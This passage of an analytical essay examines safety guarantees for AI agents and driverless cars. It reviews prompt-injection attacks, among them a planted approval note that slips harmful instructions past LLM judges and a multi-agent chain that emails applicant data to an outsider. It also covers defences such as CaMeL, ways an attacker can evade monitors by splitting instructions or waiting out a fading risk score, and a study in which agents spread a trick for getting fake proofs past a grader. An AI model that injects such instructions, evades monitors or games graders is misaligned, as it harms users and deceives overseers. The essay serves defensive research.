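With 20 actions, an increase of one percentage point raises the bound from 5% to 25%, and an increase of five points makes it useless. Ray added a 16-token note claiming an administrator's approval to 35 harmful instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. At a fixed threshold, eight of 11 judges missed significantly more of the instructions with the note than without it, by 20 to 60 percentage points.

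Calibration gave poor results even without an attacker. When Ray aimed to miss at most 5% of violations, the procedure had to set all 23 judges to block everything, because it calibrated on only 17 or 18 violations at a time and certifying that rate takes at least 19. With a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

Blocking an action also changes what an agent does next. Two agents may behave identically without a gate, but when a gate blocks an action, one may stop while the other tries a different violation. So recordings of runs without a gate can't show how well a gate will work. Ray ran an agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes without a gate, and again with gates based on language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters.

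| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller model was the safer gate mainly because it blocked most of what the agent tried to do. In a separate comparison of 389 episodes, the smaller model prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without a gate, but five others succeeded only when it was the gate. The larger model prevented 29 such attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was the gate.

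### Fixing the plan before reading the text

*Prompt injection* is text that someone plants, for example in an email or on a web page, to redirect an agent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since patched. A specially written email could cause the assistant to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

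A judge that looks for planted instructions will miss some of them. CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind, relies instead on where each piece of text came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a team channel and send him the time of a meeting.

1. A *privileged* model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: read the channel, extract the address, send the message.
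2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the channel and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the designers' policies.

If a stranger has posted "forward all messages to me" in the channel, the privileged model never reads the post, so the post doesn't add a forwarding step to the program. The stranger might still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. A policy can keep the message from going there by refusing any recipient from an untrusted source, but it would also block the legitimate message to Bob, because his real address comes from the same channel.

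*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls CaMeL's central guarantee *control-flow integrity*, meaning that untrusted text cannot make the agent take a path that is not already in its program. This is a worst-case guarantee, because it holds whatever the text contains and however skilled the attacker is. But the text can still influence which branch of the program the agent takes. If the program pays overdue invoices, a forged date can trigger a payment. A summary of a misleading document may also be misleading. CaMeL's protection against attacks on the data is only as good as its policies.

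These policies check one call at a time, so they cannot require an agent to resolve or escalate every open incident ticket before it finishes. CaMeLoT, software by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check of the whole program before it runs. It translates the program into a finite-state machine and uses a model checker to test every path. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns it as a counterexample, which the privileged model can use to repair the program. The early check also saves work when, for example, a program would isolate a computer from the network without the required approval. CaMeLoT finds the omission at the start, whereas CaMeL would find it only after a long analysis of the alert. The translation simplifies loops, so the checker may reject some safe programs. It can also prove only that the program will try to close a ticket, because closing it depends on the ticket system's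 response.

### Safe agents that pass messages

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together, even if each agent follows its own program correctly. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent had to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. It asked a second agent for the records, which contained a planted instruction, and passed the summary to a third agent that handled messages. The third agent treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

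Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool, and the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the data. They tested it without data policies on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using 949 attacks on each model.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
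|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on its own, but its zero is weaker evidence of safety than Multi-CaMeL's zeros in the last column. GPT-5.5's result may only show that the benchmark's attacks are weak, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large test in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model. Multi-CaMeL's zeros are supported by an argument that also covers attacks nobody has tried yet.

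The protection makes agents less useful. On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for the strongest two. Agents do worse partly because the privileged model has to write its program before it can see any results.

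Other tests also find that structural defences work but can make agents slower. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks succeeded about half the time against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash in one of two settings. Against CaMeL and DRIFT, which also restricts what an agent may do, most success rates were below 3%. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt, because it writes whole programs. But these faster defences let more attacks through. In *CapLite* (2026), a comparison on small models, 969 of 7,432 attacks (13%) succeeded against agents whose only protection was a repeated copy of the prompt.

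The benchmarks also have flaws. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo task in which the planted text replaces the bill the agent has to pay. No defence lets the agent complete that task, so scores for useful work under attack are sometimes too low.

### Safe steps in a long run

Schneider shows that several monitors of a single run, working side by side, together enforce all their policies. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue that protection that starts afresh with every task does not add up in this way for agents that run unattended and keep finding new work. The risk accumulates as it does over repeated tool calls. If a defence has an independent 95% chance of working in each iteration, it is more likely than not to fail within 14 iterations. If the same weakness instead decided the outcome every time, the probability of failure would stay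 at 5% however long the agent ran.

Another of their arguments does not rely on independence. An attacker can split a harmful instruction into pieces that each look harmless and plant them in separate work items, which the agent then combines using its memory. If everything a monitor observes within the iterations looks the same as during harmless work, the monitor will raise alarms equally often in both cases, however capable it is. Only evidence from outside those observations, such as a record of items the system previously rejected, can distinguish the attack from harmless work.

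Carrying a risk score from one iteration to the next doesn't stop a patient attacker if the score fades, because the attacker can wait. If an alarm sets the score to 0.9, the agent's restrictions lift below 0.3, and the score falls by a fifth each iteration, the wait is five iterations, whether the agent runs for 50 or 5,000. The researchers' system, LoopHarness, stops the score from fading once somebody breaks any of a set of fixed rules, for example by resubmitting rejected work without new authorisation. They prove that the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions then stays below a constant however long the agent runs, if every such action passes through the system and its reviewing model has some minimum chance of detecting an attack. The constant is not zero, so a single disastrous action can still get through.

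In its developers' tests, attacks through information carried between iterations succeeded 0.1% of the time against LoopHarness, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% for the other defences. LoopHarness still completed 96.9% of the target tasks when nobody attacked. The attacks exploited exactly the information that the other defences discard, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary attacks.

### Rules that people write

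*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives proofs for a group of agents bound by hand-written rules. Suppose two agents share a budget of 100,000 dollars, and one wants to spend 45,000 and the other 60,000. Either amount fits within the budget, but agents that act independently may spend both and exceed it. In Sterling's design, agents can only propose changes. A central component that knows the whole state checks each proposal against a fixed list of *invariants* (statements that must always remain true) and makes the change only if all of them would still hold. It also records every decision in a log that nobody can edit.

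Sterling proves that the invariants hold whatever the agents propose, even if a model invents facts or follows a planted instruction. Like Baheri and Wei's certificate, the proof therefore still holds if the model changes. But the system also enforces badly written invariants. For example, a payment of 90,000 dollars to a fraudster satisfies the budget rule. To prevent it, someone has to think of a rule about recipients, and the system needs a reliable record of who they are. Sterling leaves the accuracy of such outside information to other software, and recommends separate monitoring because real programs have bugs.

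*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists similar limits for its own scheme, which permits an agent to take one exact action after checking the policies and the evidence. A passed check does not establish that the recorded request is what the person meant, that the evidence is true, that the action will have the right result, or that the agent has no other way to produce the same effect. Schneider had noted this last problem in his own example, where the ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if the engineers have identified every way the program can send one. An agent that can write and run its own code has many more ways, so its designers would do better to control the network connection than to list the tools.

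## Do limited guarantees reduce harm in practice?

An agent can keep every promise about its own conduct while people around it get hurt as often as before. Suppose ordinary cars have 20 crashes per million miles and cause half of them. A new fleet causes only one crash per million miles instead of ten, but it brakes so abruptly that other drivers run into it 19 times instead of ten. The total is still 20. The fleet may also contribute to crashes it is not part of, for example when two drivers swerve round a stopped car and hit each other. The total harm therefore has three parts:

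$$H = H_{\text{caused by the agent}} + H_{\text{caused by those who hit it}} + H_{\text{elsewhere}} .$$

A promise never to be at fault limits only the first part. Whether the other two shrink or grow is a question for data.

### Who avoided the collisions?

Fraichard conjectured in 2007 that tour-guide robots with no valid guarantee stayed free of collisions only because people kept out of their way. A clean record can't settle this. Suppose a robot and the visitors get into $N$ situations that would end in a collision if neither side reacted. If the robot avoids a share $r$ of these collisions and the visitors avoid a share $q$ of the rest, the expected number of collisions is

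$$N(1-r)(1-q).$$

If visitors avoid 99.9% of collisions, a robot that never avoids anything has ten collisions in 10,000 such situations. A robot that avoids 90% by itself has one. Because attentive visitors prevent nearly all collisions, the totals show little of the difference between a bad robot and a good one.

Fraichard also describes automated forklifts and port vehicles, which run on fixed routes where few people are supposed to be. They stop for obstacles but ignore the obstacles' motion, and he notes that collisions happen. This fits the conjecture, but he gives no counts, and a forklift differs from a museum guide in many other ways.

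Engineers could test the conjecture with padded dummies on wheels. The dummies would follow paths recorded from real visitors on days without a robot, so they would move like people but never react to the robot. If the conjecture is right, a robot running the guides' software should hit them often. A second round with dummies that move aside would show how much the visitors had helped to avoid collisions.

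### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars provide far more evidence. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. On its safety data hub, Waymo compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows crashes that injured anyone, whoever was at fault.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
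|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,023 | 182 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The single-vehicle crashes help answer Fraichard's question. Nordhoff and colleagues' interviews suggest that many people are more careful around driverless cars, which could explain part of the drop in other crashes. But that caution probably doesn't explain why the cars so rarely crash on their own.

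The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage data for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and it adds an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. If it does this by dividing the reported number by 0.68, the reduction without the correction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for more severe crashes, and still finds 82% fewer that inflate an airbag and 95% fewer that cause serious injury. Its cars have not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

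In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met or might have met this test in 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and their injury crash rate was 81% lower.

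The size of the reduction depends on the benchmark for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues get 1.27, using police-reported crashes from the whole urban area with no correction for unreported ones. By their count, Waymo's injury crash rate is still 76% lower than that of human drivers. They excluded freeways for both groups but had no data on mileage by speed limit. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, so Waymo may have driven more on slow streets.

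*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports a different objection from Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT. He says Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles may be weak evidence about today's cars. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total because its fleet has grown so fast.

### At rest, at fault, or merely involved

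Crashes in which one car runs into the back of another come closest to separating the first two parts of the sum. Teoh and colleagues give these rates for crashes between two vehicles:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | −91% |
| Hit by the vehicle behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | −40% |

The two human rates are equal because every such crash has one striking and one struck vehicle. Waymo's cars hardly ever hit the car ahead, as the first rule of RSS requires. Unlike the fleet in the opening example, they did not avoid these crashes at the expense of being hit from behind more often. But the result for being hit is based on 13 crashes, and its margin of error includes no difference from human drivers.

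Waymo's newer figures are less encouraging on this point. Its cars were in 88 rear-end crashes that caused injury, where human drivers would have been in 169, but the figures don't show which vehicle hit the other. Human drivers would have been hit from behind in about 84 of the 169. If Waymo's cars still hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers do, they were hit from behind in about 80 of the 88. This rough calculation mixes two datasets, but it suggests that people drive into the back of a Waymo and cause an injury almost as often as they do with any other car.

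Waymo's cars were stopped before 28 of the 64 crashes. The other 36 suggest that the fleet is not passively safe, although some of those cars may have stopped just before impact. Even if the cars had been stopped before all 64, we could conclude little about harm, because the share of crashes that happen at rest rises both when a fleet has fewer crashes in motion and when more people run into its parked or waiting cars.

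Waymo doesn't publish judgments of fault because it regards fault as a legal question. Teoh and colleagues judged that its cars were, or may have been, the main contributor to ten of the 64 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. They have no such figure for human drivers. If human drivers are the main contributor to half of their crashes, as one would expect when most crashes involve two vehicles, Waymo's rate is about 90% lower than theirs, compared with 68% lower for all crashes.

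Insurance claims also suggest a reduction in harm. Liability insurance pays for harm that the policyholder is legally responsible for, so claims reflect fault more closely than crash counts do. According to Waymo, a study with the insurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries over 25 million miles. However, insurers can settle a claim without deciding who was to blame.

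Fault also depends on the standard used to judge it. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Waymo staff, cites an evaluation of the two driver models in UN Regulation 157. One model generally reacted later than real drivers and the other earlier, so the same crash could be unavoidable under one model and preventable under the other. A verdict on who caused a collision can also leave out harm that follows it. In 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a Waymo competitor. The car then dragged the person, probably making the injuries worse.

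Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Avoiding fault would have been enough for the first result, but the second required the software to compensate for someone else's mistakes.

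### What the crash counts leave out

These figures omit the third part of the sum. Waymo compares only crashes in which something touched its car, because police records leave out vehicles that made no contact. If two other drivers collide while avoiding a Waymo that has stopped in an awkward place, the comparison leaves out the crash. So it can't show whether the car left enough room for others when it stopped, as passive friendly safety requires.

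Robotaxis may also add traffic. Whether this increases crashes depends on how many of Waymo's miles are additional, so Waymo is wrong to argue that it would have to increase total traffic by more than 80% before crashes rose. If its crash rate is 18% of the human rate, crashes increase when fewer than 18 of every 100 Waymo miles replace miles that a person would have driven. Suppose 30 do, and for the other 70 the car is empty or carries someone who would have taken a bus. The 100 miles then cause as many crashes as 18 human-driven miles and prevent as many as 30, so crashes fall by 40%, compared with 82% if all 100 miles replaced human driving.

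Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because a crash is less likely to hurt someone if one of the vehicles has nobody inside. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it is unrelated to how well the car drives.

Despite these gaps, the data are good evidence that Waymo's cars hurt fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same kind of street, but they don't show that any particular guarantee reduces harm. The cars have no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone, they are designed to keep to the speed limit, and remote staff help them in confusing situations. Any of these could account for much of the difference. Waymo decides whether its software is ready by arguing in a safety case for an "absence of unreasonable risk", which is not one of the guarantees examined here. To measure what a guarantee contributes,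 a company would have to run otherwise identical cars with and without it, as Paine and colleagues did with simulated boats.

### A hazard without a collision

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers during a traffic break, when patrol cars hold back all the vehicles behind them (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). From 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

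Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A department spokesperson told KQED that the danger came from "recurring incursions" into zones with workers, vehicles and equipment (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, and Waymo had paused its freeway rides then too.

Waymo's crash comparison doesn't capture these incidents, because it excludes freeways and the incidents involved no crashes. They don't necessarily violate the weaker guarantees either. A car that enters a closed lane slowly enough to stop before it touches anyone is passively safe, and RSS assigns responsibility only for collisions. Yet road workers rely on the closure to keep traffic out, and an officer who holds back traffic usually has a reason to keep the road ahead clear. If the workers had to watch for the cars and get out of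 their way, the lack of collisions would be partly due to them, as Fraichard suspected it was with the museum visitors.

The department in effect defined harm more broadly, so that entering the closure was already a failure. This makes sense for a regulator, because cars enter work zones often enough for it to count the entries long before anyone dies in one. Regulators could also count other warning signs, such as the times a car forces others to brake hard or blocks an emergency vehicle.

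### If everyone complied

Passive safety and RSS each have a proof that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules, but nobody has come close to testing this on public roads. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars covered about one mile for every 4,400 that people drove in the same urban areas. If cars met at random, about one encounter in 20 million would have been between two Waymos.

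The proof also becomes useful only slowly as more cars comply. If a share $p$ of cars complies and cars meet at random, both cars comply in $p^2$ of encounters. That is 25% when 50% of cars comply, and 81% when 90% do.

Running the same software doesn't guarantee that cars follow the same rules, either. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor incidents in spring 2023 in which one Cruise car sideswiped another. The incidents show that two cars from the same company can still misjudge each other, but they don't refute the proofs, since nothing suggests that Cruise's cars met the proofs' conditions.

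A promise of zero collisions therefore seems unrealistic on streets with pedestrians, cyclists and old cars. It is more plausible in a warehouse where one operator controls every vehicle and keeps people out. Better driving can still reduce crashes on public roads, where Waymo's crash rate was far below the human rate even though nearly everyone else drove as before.

### When agents copy one another

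In the proofs, each party's compliance is fixed, but among AI agents that share information, one agent's conduct can change how others behave. tbreak summarises *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), in which 100 agents worked on automatically graded problems. In the first documented run, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one found a way to get fake proofs past the grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and the group cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes.

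About 24% of the agents objected. They checked the fake proofs, warned others, filed complaints and proposed stricter checks, but they had no way to stop the cheating. An agent could therefore behave properly throughout and still make little difference to the result.

It is uncertain how strongly such behaviour spreads. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up exploits from a message board. They were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may mainly have encouraged agents that were inclined to cheat anyway.

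Cheating a grader also differs from breaking a safety rule, because it brought the agents closer to finishing their task and hurt nobody directly. The closest parallel is breaking a safety rule that slows an agent down, such as waiting for approval before changing a live database. If each of 100 agents has an independent 99% chance of keeping such a rule, all of them keep it only about 37% of the time. If the agents can see that one of them skipped the approval and finished sooner, their chances are no longer independent, and one violation can lead to many.

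Engineers can reduce this risk by enforcing the rule outside the agents, so that it doesn't depend on the habits they pick up. But the grader was also an outside check, and once one agent had found its weakness, every agent with access to the library could exploit it. A gate that has stopped 100 agents separately may therefore fail against all of them when they share a library.
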